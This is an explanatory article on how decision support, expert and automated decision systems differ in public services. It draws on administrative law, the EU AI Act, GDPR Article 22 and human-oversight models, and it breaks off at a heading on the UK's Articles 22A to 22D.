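# Automated Decision Systems, Decision Support Systems and Expert Systems in Public Services: How They Differ and Why It Matters

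## What the three kinds of system are

Public bodies use three broad kinds of software to decide, or help decide, what people receive from the state and what they owe it. A decision support system gives a person information, analysis or recommendations, and the person makes the decision. An expert system draws conclusions by applying written rules to the facts of a case. Its builders take those rules from experts or legislation. An automated decision system makes the decision without a person.

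Everyday usage is looser. *Bytes vs. Brains* (2005), an article in Government Executive, a magazine for US federal managers, uses "decision systems" and "expert systems" interchangeably, whether the criteria come from specialists, statute or patterns in data. Australian agencies changed the name over time. In the 2007 speech *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making*, McMillan, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, referred to "expert systems, as they were then called" when discussing a report only three years old. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), the current guide for those agencies, applies "automated system" to any computer system that automates part or all of an administrative decision process, including one that only shows an official the relevant case law. The scholarly chapter *New Machinery of Government* has a similarly wide definition, under which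 the output may "assist or even displace" an official's decision.

The breadth of the category has legal consequences. Australian privacy rules that start on 10 December 2026 require organisations to explain certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, the rules may cover ordinary software even when a person makes the final decision.

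### The parts of each system

Decision support began in business schools. Watson (2018), in *Revisiting Ralph Sprague's Framework for Developing Decision Support Systems*, describes how Sprague, a professor at the University of Hawaii, came to see a decision support system as a combination of data, models and dialog. The data are the organisation's own records and any it obtains from outside. The models are formulas, forecasts or simulations that work on those data. The dialog is the interface through which a manager runs the models and tries out alternatives. Cabrera, Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy human-centric based Automated Decision-Making Systems*, regard the store of models as the part that separates decision support from other information systems. On that view, a database screen that retrieves a claimant's file becomes decision support only when the official can also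 change a figure and see the effect.

Expert systems came out of university research on artificial intelligence. The Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems* (1983), a briefing for its members, described programs that add "judgement, rules of thumb and human experience" to plain facts and perform a rudimentary form of reasoning. An expert system has a knowledge base, an inference engine and a user interface. In the usual design, the knowledge base holds the subject's rules and facts, and the inference engine applies the rules that fit the case, feeding each conclusion into the next rule. The interface collects the user's answers and displays the result. Because the rules are separate from the engine, a maintainer can change a rule without rewriting the program, and the user can see which rules produced the conclusion. However, Cabrera and colleagues point out that an expert system cannot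 respond adequately to a situation that its knowledge base leaves out.

An automated decision system needs inputs, a decision model and execution. The inputs come from an online form or another agency's records. The decision model, which may be a set of rules or a statistical formula, turns them into an outcome. Execution puts the outcome into effect by paying out money, entering a permit in a register or posting a refusal. Even a one-line formula connected to a payment run decides cases without anyone's help, although Cabrera and colleagues include machine-learning models among the necessary components.

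Large government systems often combine these three kinds of system. McMillan described the claims system of Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs, which handled every stage from lodgement through medical evaluation to payment and notification. It also guided officers through more than 2,000 pages of legislation and over 9,700 rules. The rules form an expert system, the guidance is decision support, and the payment and notification are automated execution. By the department's own estimate, 30% fewer officers were deciding 30% more claims than under manual processing, or nearly twice as many claims per officer. These figures are much better evidence of speed and cost than of whether veterans received the right amount.

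### Simon's stages and the structured decision

Herbert Simon, the American theorist of organisations, gave the oldest systematic answer to the question of which decisions a computer can take over. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), he divided decision-making into three stages. Intelligence, in the military sense, is the search for conditions that call for a decision. Design is inventing and analysing possible courses of action. Choice is selecting one of them. The stages overlap, since designing an option may send the decision-maker back for more information, and each stage can contain smaller decisions with stages of their own. Pomerol and Adam (2008), in *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems*, present the model with a fourth stage, review.

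Simon also distinguished "programmed" decisions, which are routine and have a definite procedure, from "nonprogrammed" ones, which are novel or too important for a standard method. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) combined this distinction with his three stages of decision-making. They preferred the words "structured" and "unstructured" because these describe the problem rather than the computer. A decision is fully structured when people can write a rule for every stage. Their example is restocking a warehouse whose demand, delivery times and costs are well known. A fall in stock below a set level reveals the problem, a formula gives the quantity to order, and the order follows automatically. A decision is semi-structured when people cannot write such rules for one or two of the stages. When they cannot do so for any of the three, a computer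 can offer only data and useful ways of displaying them.

Gorry and Scott Morton thought the boundary could move. Restocking had once been the work of a well-paid middle manager, but by 1971 a formula did it better, on average, for standard items. They expected more decisions to follow as people came to understand them.

Seven years later, Scott Morton (1978), in *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems*, used the stages to separate systems that make decisions from systems that support them. Scott Morton argued that a computer can replace the decision-maker when people can specify intelligence, design and choice unambiguously in advance. The environment must also be predictable, or at least free of time pressure, and the task must need no special communication between managers or departments. For example, large companies with many fast-moving sales already ran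 programs that held the necessary rules and decided whether a customer could buy on credit. When one or two stages still need judgment, the manager has to stay involved, and the computer's job is to improve what the manager does. Scott Morton claimed that in these semi-structured cases, person and machine together do better than either alone.

Scott Morton used chess to illustrate this. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is fully structured, and a program can play it without fault. Chess in 1978 was not fully structured, and no program seriously troubled a good player, so he proposed a program that would help the player. In the opening, it would offer great moves from past games. In the middle game, it would point out obvious moves or pitfalls and answer "what if" questions about moves the player had in mind. In the endgame, where few pieces remain, it could search every continuation and take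 over the play. The division of labour changes within a single game, and a designer can likewise divide a decision into parts and treat them differently.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which fits the prediction that the boundary would move. Later chess programs, however, judge positions with neural networks that derived their weights from millions of games, so nobody specified those judgments in advance. Scott Morton's condition therefore describes well when people can hand over a decision by writing rules for it, but it is a poor guide to what software can now do without such rules. The condition also considers only effectiveness. A company may delegate a credit check because the program does it well, but a public body also needs legal permission.

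### One housing claim

An invented scheme makes the differences concrete. A housing allowance covers a tenant's monthly rent up to a cap of 700, less 30% of any monthly income above 500. For a tenant whose rent is at or above the cap, the award is

award = 700 − 0.30 × (income − 500)

when income is more than 500, and it never falls below zero. A tenant with an income of 1,500 is 1,000 over the threshold, loses 300 and receives 400. The allowance runs out at an income of about 2,833. All three of Simon's stages have a rule: the arrival of a claim shows that someone must decide, and the formula leaves a single lawful amount to choose.

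With a decision support system, the software does the arithmetic and an officer decides which facts to put into it. The officer opens the claim and sees the tenant's declaration of 1,500 beside the employer's payroll record, which shows an average of 1,300 over the last three months because the tenant only recently started working extra shifts. The officer enters each figure in turn, and the screen shows awards of 400 and 460. The officer then confirms by telephone that the new hours are permanent, uses the 1,500 figure and approves the award of 400.

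An expert system takes the same officer, or the tenant at home, through a series of questions about rent, household and income. It then displays its conclusion with the rules behind it:

1. Rent is at or above 700, so the eligible rent is 700.
2. Income is 1,500, which exceeds 500 by 1,000, so the deduction is 300.
3. The award is the eligible rent less the deduction: 400.

A user who doubts the result can see which rule to dispute. But if the scheme treats students differently and nobody wrote a rule for them, the system will give a student the wrong answer, and the display will look as orderly as it does for anyone else.

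An automated decision system takes the income figure from the tax authority, calculates an award of 400, orders the payment and sends the letter without any officer seeing the claim. The formula and the award are the same in all three cases, but the cases differ in who settles the facts and who, if anyone, reviews the calculation before payment. If the tax authority's figure is out of date, the officer in the first case has a chance to notice before payment, while the automated system leaves the tenant to notice afterwards.

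Real schemes are much less tidy than the invented one. French housing benefits have grown in layers since 1945, and Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, report that they reach more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about 18 billion euros a year. For the study *Rules, Computation and Politics*, researchers without access to the official source code rebuilt the calculation and met the ministry staff who write the housing law. They identified three types of small choice that programmers had made unnoticed while translating the law into code: imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". The invented scheme also requires such choices. Its rule does not state whether "income" means pay before or after tax, or which month counts, and somebody must decide both before a program can run. A decision may look fully specified in advance because a programmer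 filled in what the legislature left open.

### Written rules and learned models

All the software in the housing example so far is rule-based, meaning that people wrote its rules in advance. Some laws are easier to turn into such rules than others. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) argues that some areas of law leave little room for interpretation and in effect describe an algorithm, and it presents a programming language for writing such law as code. Even these laws are hard to code, because statutes layer exceptions over general rules across many scattered paragraphs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that most work on machine-readable legislation is still at the pilot stage and concentrates on prescriptive matters such as benefit eligibility and tax calculation. In one of its examples, the government of New South Wales translated a community gaming regulation into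 code in 2020, and its consumer regulator used that code to build a working compliance tool. Agencies had rule-based systems long before these pilots, as the 9,700 rules for veterans' claims show.

A learned model gets its rules or weights from data. Suppose the housing agency has records of past claims that investigators checked, each showing whether the claimant misreported anything. A machine-learning program finds combinations of features, such as irregular earnings or a recent change of address, that were more common among the misreported claims, and gives each feature a weight. The agency then runs the new claim through the model, which gives the tenant with an income of 1,500 a risk score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

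The score does not change the award of 400. It is used to decide whether to suspect the tenant, and it is based on resemblance to earlier cases, whereas the award formula uses the tenant's own rent and income. The scheme does not specify the model's weights. They depend heavily on the training records, and if investigators used to check some groups more than others, the records will reflect that. France's family benefits agency has used a model of this type. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* found that the model systematically gave higher scores to vulnerable people, including single parents and recipients of disability benefits.

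A learned model can play different roles in a service. If the score of 0.8 appears on an officer's screen next to the payroll record, the model is part of a decision support system. If any score above 0.7 stops the payment automatically, the same model with the same weights is part of an automated decision system. Credit scoring has been used in both ways for decades. Watson lists it among the models in Sprague's decision support system for banks, while Scott Morton gave computerised credit checks as an example of a decision made by the machine.

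### Administrative decisions and discretion

Administrative law attaches its duties to the decision more than to the software. An administrative decision is a decision by a public body that affects a person's legal rights, interests or privileges, and the Government of Canada (2024) also includes decisions that could affect them. The award of 400 plainly qualifies. The use of the risk score may also qualify, because the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists "launching an investigation into an individual's conduct" as an example. The Canadian directive covers both full automation, where the system makes the decision alone, and partial automation, where it contributes to a decision that a person makes or completes.

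Discretion is the freedom the law leaves an official to choose between outcomes in a case. Legislatures create it so that officials can fit the outcome to a person's circumstances. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, signs that a statute gives discretion include the word "may", a range of options, and a broad standard such as "fit and proper person". The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for Australian officials who commission bills, separates decisions on objective criteria from decisions that involve judgement. The second group includes both true discretions and evaluative questions, such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts.

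The housing formula contains neither. If a clause allowed the agency to disregard some or all of a tenant's income in cases of hardship, an income of 1,500 could lawfully produce any award from 400 to 700. A decision support system could show the officer evidence of debts or illness. An expert system could flag the clause and prompt the officer for reasons. An automated system that paid 400 to everyone with that income would remove a choice the legislature had left to the agency.

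A decision can be discretionary even if it is structured in Simon's sense. An analyst who studied thousands of hardship decisions might predict the next one very accurately. In a company, that would be a reason to move the decision across Gorry and Scott Morton's line and free the manager for other work, but an official in a public body would still have the legal power to decide otherwise. Even where there is no discretion, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises that a system which itself makes a decision under legislation needs express authority in that legislation.

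### Digitising a process and reorganising a service

The housing agency could adopt any of these systems without changing much about how it works. It could scan its paper forms, put the claim online and give officers a calculator, while tenants still applied, waited and reported each change of income as before. This is digitisation, which moves the same process to a new medium. Cabrera and colleagues distinguish it from digital transformation, which changes the organisation's operating model and its relations with the people who use it. For the allowance, transformation might mean abolishing the claim form. The agency would take rents from a tenancy register and incomes from the tax authority, recalculate the allowance every month and write to tenants who had never applied. Officers would spend their time on disputed records and hardship instead of routine claims.

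Reorganisation on that scale needs reliable data from other bodies, legal authority to use the data, and staff who can correct a mistake before it recurs every month. It does not require machine learning. Cabrera and colleagues compare choosing the technology first to building a house from the roof down, and they warn against using an automated decision system where a spreadsheet would do. The housing formula fits in a single spreadsheet cell, and most of the work in automating it would be deciding whose income figure to trust.

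## The view that the technique tells them apart

The advice not to automate what a spreadsheet can do is part of a larger argument by Cabrera and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Granada, that the three kinds of system differ in technique. They describe decision support systems and expert systems as standard software, which generally lacks the features of artificial intelligence, and automated decision systems as AI-based. An organisation that confuses the three may choose the wrong tool.

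Cabrera and colleagues trace the confusion to two misuses of the word "AI". The first, which they regard as a form of fraud, is calling a product AI because it contains a technique that AI researchers also use. The second, which they attribute to ignorance, is assuming that ordinary software must be AI because it is advanced technology.

Their comparison covers six features:

| Feature | Expert system | Decision support system | Automated decision system |
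|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Imitate an expert's thinking | Help a person analyse data and choose | Decide without a person |
| Knowledge | Rules | Knowledge, data and models | Machine learning |
| Problems | Narrow and well defined | Complex, with partial structure or none | Large-scale, in real time |
| Reasoning | Deduction | Analysis, simulation, optimisation | Prediction by learned models |
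| User's part | Limited | Interactive | Minimal |
| Learning | None | Limited | Learns from data |

The purpose row follows the usual definitions, while the knowledge row links automated decisions to machine learning. In the problems row, an expert system suits a single benefit with clear conditions, a decision support system suits the semi-structured decisions that Gorry and Scott Morton described, and an automated decision system suits large numbers of cases that need an immediate answer.

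The reasoning row matters most for the people affected. A deduction is correct whenever its rules and facts are correct, but a prediction can be wrong about a particular person even when the data are accurate and the model works as intended. The user's part is largest in decision support, and an automated decision system may have no user. The last row, learning, describes how a system changes over time. An expert system stays the same until somebody edits it.

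### An inference from the British Nationality Act

The best argument for the view is that people can read written rules and trace a conclusion back through them. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) showed how this works on a real statute, translating most of the UK's 1981 citizenship law into a form of logic that the programming language Prolog can run. Sadri, then a student, did the translation in two months without expert legal help. A demonstration version ran about 150 rules on a small computer, and the team estimated that the complete Act would need about 500.

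Each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. Under section 1(1), a person born in the UK after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent is a citizen or is settled in the country. In the published example, a user asks whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program works backwards from the conclusion to the facts that would establish it:

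1. Peter is a citizen on that date if he is alive, acquired citizenship on or before it, and has not lost it since. The user confirms that he is alive.
2. He acquired citizenship at birth if he was born in the UK on or after 1 January 1983, when the Act took effect, and had a qualifying parent. The user gives his date of birth as 3 May 1983 and confirms that he was born in the UK.
3. His father, William, qualifies if he was a British citizen on 3 May 1983. The user reports that on 31 December 1982 William was a citizen of the UK and Colonies with the right of abode. The Act turned such people into British citizens the next day, so William qualifies.
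4. Peter never renounced his citizenship, and nobody deprived him of it. The program concludes that he is a British citizen under section 1(1).

When the program asks for the name of Peter's father, the user can type "why" to see the chain of rules that makes the question relevant. After the program reaches a conclusion, the user can type "how" to see the rule behind it and the conditions the program found to be true, and can then ask "how" about any of those conditions.

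Every term in Peter's case is concrete, but elsewhere the Act uses undefined phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". Sergot and colleagues made the program assume that a vague condition is met and state that condition in its answer, so it would conclude that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character". A person must then judge whether he is. They handled discretion similarly. Where the Secretary of State may extend a time limit from twelve months to six years, one rule covers the ordinary case and a second applies only if the Secretary of State decides that it should.

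Staying close to the statute also makes a program easier to maintain. Routen and Bench-Capon (1991), in *Hierarchical formalizations*, give the example of a UK pension for people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948, which meant 65 for men and 60 for women. An expert asked about it in August 1978 might well have said that it was for men over 95 and women over 90. A program built on that answer would have been wrong within a year, because the expert gave ages and entitlement depends on date of birth. A rule that follows the statute stays correct, and a reviewer can check it against the statute's text. If Parliament changes the pensionable age, a maintainer edits one definition.

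### What changes when software learns from data

The weights in a learned model come from its training records rather than from sections of a statute, and errors in those records carry over into the weights. Suppose the housing agency's investigators used to record shift workers' honest mistakes as misreporting. A model trained on those records would give too much weight to irregular earnings. Later shift workers would then receive higher risk scores, and nobody would find the error by comparing the model with housing law.

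Retraining can also change a decision when neither the law nor the tenant's circumstances have changed. If the agency retrains its model on a new year's investigations, the score of the tenant with an income of 1,500 might fall from 0.8 to 0.6. If the system automatically suspends payments for scores above 0.7, the tenant would lose the payment under the old model but keep it under the new one. To explain the difference, an official would have to refer to other people's records, whereas with written rules the official could point to the edit that changed the outcome.

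These are good reasons to treat the two techniques differently, but learned models vary a great deal in how hard they are to read. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) presents two credit scorecards built from 150,000 borrower records. The final form of each is a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand. In a published excerpt, a borrower gains 8 points for having no past payment between 30 and 59 days late, and loses 13 for having one. Every 20 points double the odds of repayment, so the 21-point difference means that one such late payment roughly halves them. The clerk can trace any score to its parts, but cannot tell from the table why a late payment loses the borrower 13 points rather than 10, because that number came from the data.

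### Rule-based software under the EU AI Act

The European Union also tried to distinguish systems by technique when it defined what its AI Act covers. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and the system may adapt after deployment but need not. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* includes the consolidated text, which shows that the EU kept this wording when it amended the Act in July 2026. Autonomy does little to narrow the definition, because ordinary software also runs without intervention once somebody starts it, so whether a system meets the definition depends mostly on whether it "infers".

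Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It also names two families of technique that enable inference: machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which reason from encoded knowledge. An expert system seems to fit both the exclusion and the second family, since people wrote all its rules and it reasons from them.

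The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list expert systems among the AI techniques and give early programs for medical diagnosis as a prominent example. They exclude software that follows fixed, human-programmed rules without learning or logic-based inference, such as a database search or a standard spreadsheet. On this reading, the housing formula in a spreadsheet cell is not AI, but the same formula written as three rules for an inference engine might be, even though the tenant receives 400 in both cases.

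The guidelines do not apply even this distinction consistently, because a later passage mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" and gives no test for recognising them. When the Commission first published the guidance in February 2025, Data Protection Report's legal commentary *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) took it to mean that basic rules fall outside the definition and complex rules fall inside it, even if humans alone wrote them. That is probably the most workable reading, but agencies would still have to guess how many rules or exceptions make a system complex. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

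Simple learned models are at the other edge of the definition. Poretschkin's scale, which does not cover expert systems, grades systems by how far data shape the way they turn inputs into outputs. At level 0, people specify everything. At level 1, data only set the numbers in a fixed formula, and at level 2 they also select among alternatives that people listed. At level 3, data determine the structure itself, as in a learned decision tree. At level 4, which includes deep neural networks, data also determine how the model represents its inputs.

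The first credit scorecard is at level 3 and the second at level 1, although both used logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that turns weighted factors into a probability. For the first, a program chose the boundaries between bands, such as income bands, and selected the variables. For the second, analysts did both by hand, and only the weights came from data. The two performed almost equally well on borrowers held back for testing. The first had an 85.17% chance of ranking a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter, and the second had an 85.02% chance.

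Level 3 fits the Act's idea of deriving a model from data, but whether Level 1 falls within the definition is disputed. The guidelines appear to exclude logistic regression, in a paragraph that Poretschkin calls confusing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' statement *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) places it within the definition. If the exclusion stands, one scorecard is AI and the other is not, although they would serve the same lending decision almost equally well. A lender could take its scorecard outside the definition by having analysts draw the bands.

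The Act therefore only partly supports Cabrera and colleagues' view. Like them, it treats some fixed rules as ordinary software, but it counts at least some expert systems as AI. It covers recommendations as well as decisions, so a system that only advises can still be AI. Canada avoids the problem for its federal agencies by including rule-based systems in its directive on automated decisions.

### One set of rules, several roles

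Cabrera and colleagues make concessions that undermine much of their own table. They write that a decision support system can decide on its own, although it more commonly makes recommendations, and they describe an expert system as a specific type of decision support system. They also accept that an automated decision system may run on written rules and may only propose, as when it shortlists applicants for an apartment and a person chooses whom to invite. Either technique can therefore appear in any of the table's three columns.

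The table can fairly be read as a description of typical products rather than a set of definitions, and a buyer does benefit from knowing what is typical. But the automated housing allowance, a very ordinary public system, has the purpose listed in the third column and the rules, deduction and lack of learning listed in the first. An agency that relied on the table could conclude that it had bought an expert system and overlook that no officer would see the claims.

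A project on Supplementary Benefit, then the UK's payment for people whose other income did not meet their needs, separates the rules from their use even more clearly. *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, by Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues, describes the project, which began at Imperial College London in April 1986. The legislation filled some 600 pages, and the clerks who applied it had no formal legal training. Two people new to the work wrote about 450 logical rules in around two months. They estimated that these covered 90% of the relevant provisions.

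The team did not want to tie these rules to a particular use. One system could help a clerk assess a claim, and another could tell claimants what they were likely to receive. A third could check the clerk's assessment by "looking over the shoulder of the user", pointing out disagreements and leaving the clerk to resolve them. Each use would need additions. For instance, one provision concerned people who care for a "severely disabled" person. A clerk could settle whether the person was severely disabled by looking up their benefit history, but an adviser might not have access to it and would need to ask other questions.

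Bench-Capon and colleagues called this picture idealised. The additions might grow until two separate sets of rules would have been simpler, and the partners building the actual assessment and advice systems were starting from separate handbooks. The project is therefore weak evidence that reuse is practical, but better evidence that the rules don't determine the system's role, since nothing in those 450 rules settles whether a clerk will make the decision. Routen and Bench-Capon similarly wrote that a program can make its user aware of the logical consequences of a law, and that what the user does with them "is a separate matter".

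The project also weakens the claim that written rules are easy to check. The regulations defined full-time paid work with an exception for some self-employed people, and a straightforward translation of this definition was circular. Removing the circularity meant that nobody could ever fall under the exception. The team found this fault by careful analysis but could not guarantee that it had caught every similar one. A reviewer who can read each rule will still find it much harder to see a fault that arises from several rules together.

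Another weakness of the label "standard software" is that it depends on the date. Sergot and colleagues presented the translation of legislation as a way to develop and test artificial intelligence. The Supplementary Benefit work had ties to a government-funded demonstration of AI techniques for decision support in large organisations that apply legislation. So in 1986 the same field of work counted as both AI and decision support. Expert systems came to look standard as people got used to them. The Commission builds this change into its guidelines, under which many years of established use can indicate that a system does only basic data processing.

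Cabrera and colleagues could answer that the early label was a mistake, since using a technique from AI does not mean that AI is solving the problem. But their examples of such techniques include neural networks and deep learning. If using deep learning does not make a system AI, then using machine learning cannot be what makes automated decision systems AI-based. Their general account of AI also includes knowledge representation and reasoning, which is what expert systems do.

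The problem with this view is that only "expert system" describes how software reaches a conclusion, while "decision support system" and "automated decision system" describe what happens to the conclusion afterwards. The Nationality Act program is an expert system when a caseworker consults it. If an agency connected it to a register of citizens and let it make the entries, it would still be an expert system, but it would also be an automated decision system. Someone would first have to decide how to handle "good character".

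Knowing the technique still helps an agency decide how to look for errors. With written rules, a lawyer can compare each rule with the statute and a tester can run cases that combine several exceptions. With a learned model, whether it advises an officer or stops payments itself, the agency needs to examine the training records, measure errors for different groups of people and repeat the checks after each retraining. Readable rules make some mistakes easier to find, but only if someone checks them, and rule-based systems have also done serious harm in benefits administration.

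## The view that the final human decision tells them apart

An agency can also classify its software by who makes the final decision, without reading the rules or weights. The software is decision support if an official makes that decision and an automated decision system if no official does. How simple or advanced the software is doesn't matter, so an expert system can be either.

The case for this view starts from the fact that legislation usually gives a power to the holder of an office, such as a minister or a commissioner, and administrative law governs how that person uses it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions under UK law, lists the main duties. Officials must take all relevant considerations into account and follow a fair procedure. They must not "fetter" their discretion, which means committing in advance to one answer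 regardless of the case. In some contexts they must also give reasons.

Only someone who can reach a different answer can perform these duties. The housing scheme's hardship clause allows awards from 400 to 700, so an officer who reads a tenant's letter about medical debts can choose 550, write down why, and defend that figure before a tribunal. If a system decides by income alone, the letter has no effect on the award and nobody can explain why the debts did not count. This is equally true whether the system uses written rules or learned weights.

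The idea has been part of data protection law since its early days. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces it to a French law of January 1978, under which no court decision that involved assessing a person's behaviour could rest solely on automated processing.

### Ten levels and four stages

In the same year, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, published a scale of ten levels of automation. The table paraphrases the scale's later, widely used wording and applies it to a tenant who asks for a higher award under the hardship clause.

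| Level | What the computer does | At the housing agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer works everything out on paper |
| 2 | Presents all the options | The screen shows the range from 400 to 700 |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows 400, 550 and 700 |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends 550 |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It pays 550 once the officer clicks "approve" |
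| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | It pays 550 after 24 hours unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | It pays and sends the officer a list |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | It pays, and the officer can look the payment up |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | It pays and reports only the claims it selects |
| 10 | Does everything and ignores the person | It pays, and no officer hears of it |

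Decision support systems belong at levels 2 to 4, and automated decision systems at levels 7 to 10. An expert system that offers a single conclusion, as the Nationality Act program did for Peter, is at level 4. Levels 5 and 6 are harder to place, and anyone who classifies systems by the final human decision has to draw the line between them.

A single number is too crude to describe automation in most public systems. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level. A typical decision support system automates much of the first two, since it fetches the payroll record and calculates the award for each income figure. It may suggest an award at the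 third stage, and the officer authorises the payment at the fourth. An expert system that questions its user automates little of the first stage, but it does the analysis and suggests an answer. An automated decision system automates the last two stages to a high level, and usually the first two as well.

The final human decision belongs to the third stage and depends on the two before it. If the system never retrieves the letter about medical debts, even an officer with complete freedom to choose will decide without it. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work and can create new demands on them. In the housing example, the officer had to reconcile two income figures because the software had found both.

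### The necessary link and the corrector

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 changes the kind of role the person has, although the scale presents it as one more increment. At level 5 the process cannot produce an effective decision without the officer's approval, a role they compare to a gate. At level 6 the officer is more like a switch, because the process runs by default and the officer can stop it or change the result. Baum and Laux call the first role "constitutive" and the second "corrective", as more exact versions of "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", which researchers and lawyers use in conflicting ways.

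One way to tell the roles apart is by what happens if the officer is ill for a week and nobody fills in. Claims pile up unpaid at level 5, but every payment still goes out at level 6.

How carefully an officer checks claims does not affect this classification. An officer who must sign off every award is necessary to the decision, even if the signing is pure routine. An officer at level 6 may study every claim and let them all through. The awards will then be the same as if nobody had looked, although this officer would have caught a bad one.

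People who correct a system's decisions also differ in when they can act. Among them, only an officer who watches claims as they come in can stop or change the decision on a particular tenant's claim before it reaches the tenant and takes effect. An auditor who reads last week's decisions and adjusts the settings can improve only later ones. A manager can set limits in advance, for example by barring the system from refusing any claim that mentions illness, and revise them after seeing how they work.

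The classification applies to one decision at a time. The housing agency might require an officer's approval for hardship awards while its software suspends payments automatically, so the same officer is a necessary step in the awards but can at most correct the suspensions. Baum and Laux warn that combining the two roles causes problems, because a person who has to keep the process moving may be too involved to oversee it. They suggest adding an independent reviewer who looks at patterns across many decisions.

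### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Union wrote a version of this view into Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The article restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if they have a legal effect on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. The housing award would qualify, and so would an automatic suspension triggered by a risk score.

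Most disputes about Article 22 are over the word "solely". In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities issued joint guidance saying that human involvement must be meaningful rather than token. A decision therefore still falls under the article if an officer approves every score without reading it. The 2023 SCHUFA judgment extended the article to some scores that one organisation produces and another relies on.

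Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in three cases: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, and when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Public bodies will more often rely on legal authorisation, in which case the law must include suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

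Other articles of the GDPR entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Rijo notes that the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that considers these a trade secret cannot refuse to answer, but must put that claim to the authority or court. This partly answers the worry that automation leaves nobody to give reasons, because the organisation must explain the decision even though no official made it.

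The 2017 guidance also interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds an organisation even if nobody complains, although the text is worded as a person's "right" not to be subject to such decisions. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would instead restate the article as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are lawful. It would also let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the decision. That change would do little for a benefits agency, which acts under statute rather than contract. In October 2026 Rijo still described the original article as the law in force.

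Baum and Laux consider the article's wording weak protection. Read literally, it favours an inattentive officer at level 5, who takes part in every decision, over an attentive officer at level 6, who takes part only when something goes wrong. They prefer Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. They take this to mean that the overseer must be prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene. The guidance on token reviews narrows the gap between the two articles, but it also means that a regulator can no longer settle a case by finding a person somewhere in the process, because someone has to establish what that person did.

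### The Uber deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 to Uber, the ride-hailing company, and fined it 824,990,000 euros. The case began in 2020, when a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands.

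CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) summarises the findings. Uber deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily when it suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently when customer ratings were low. The Dutch authority classed these as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". They affected drivers significantly, since a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money through the platform. Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* quotes the authority's statement about a violation of the "prohibition of fully automated decision-making". The authority therefore read the article as a prohibition, as the 2017 guidance had. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

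Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters) that Uber will appeal the decision and says its policies include human reviews. The timing of those reviews could matter a great deal. Under Article 22, human intervention on request is a safeguard for someone who has already received an automated decision, so a review after the deactivation would not make the deactivation less automated. Because the authority found no human involvement at all, the case offers little guidance on how much a reviewer has to do.

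### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

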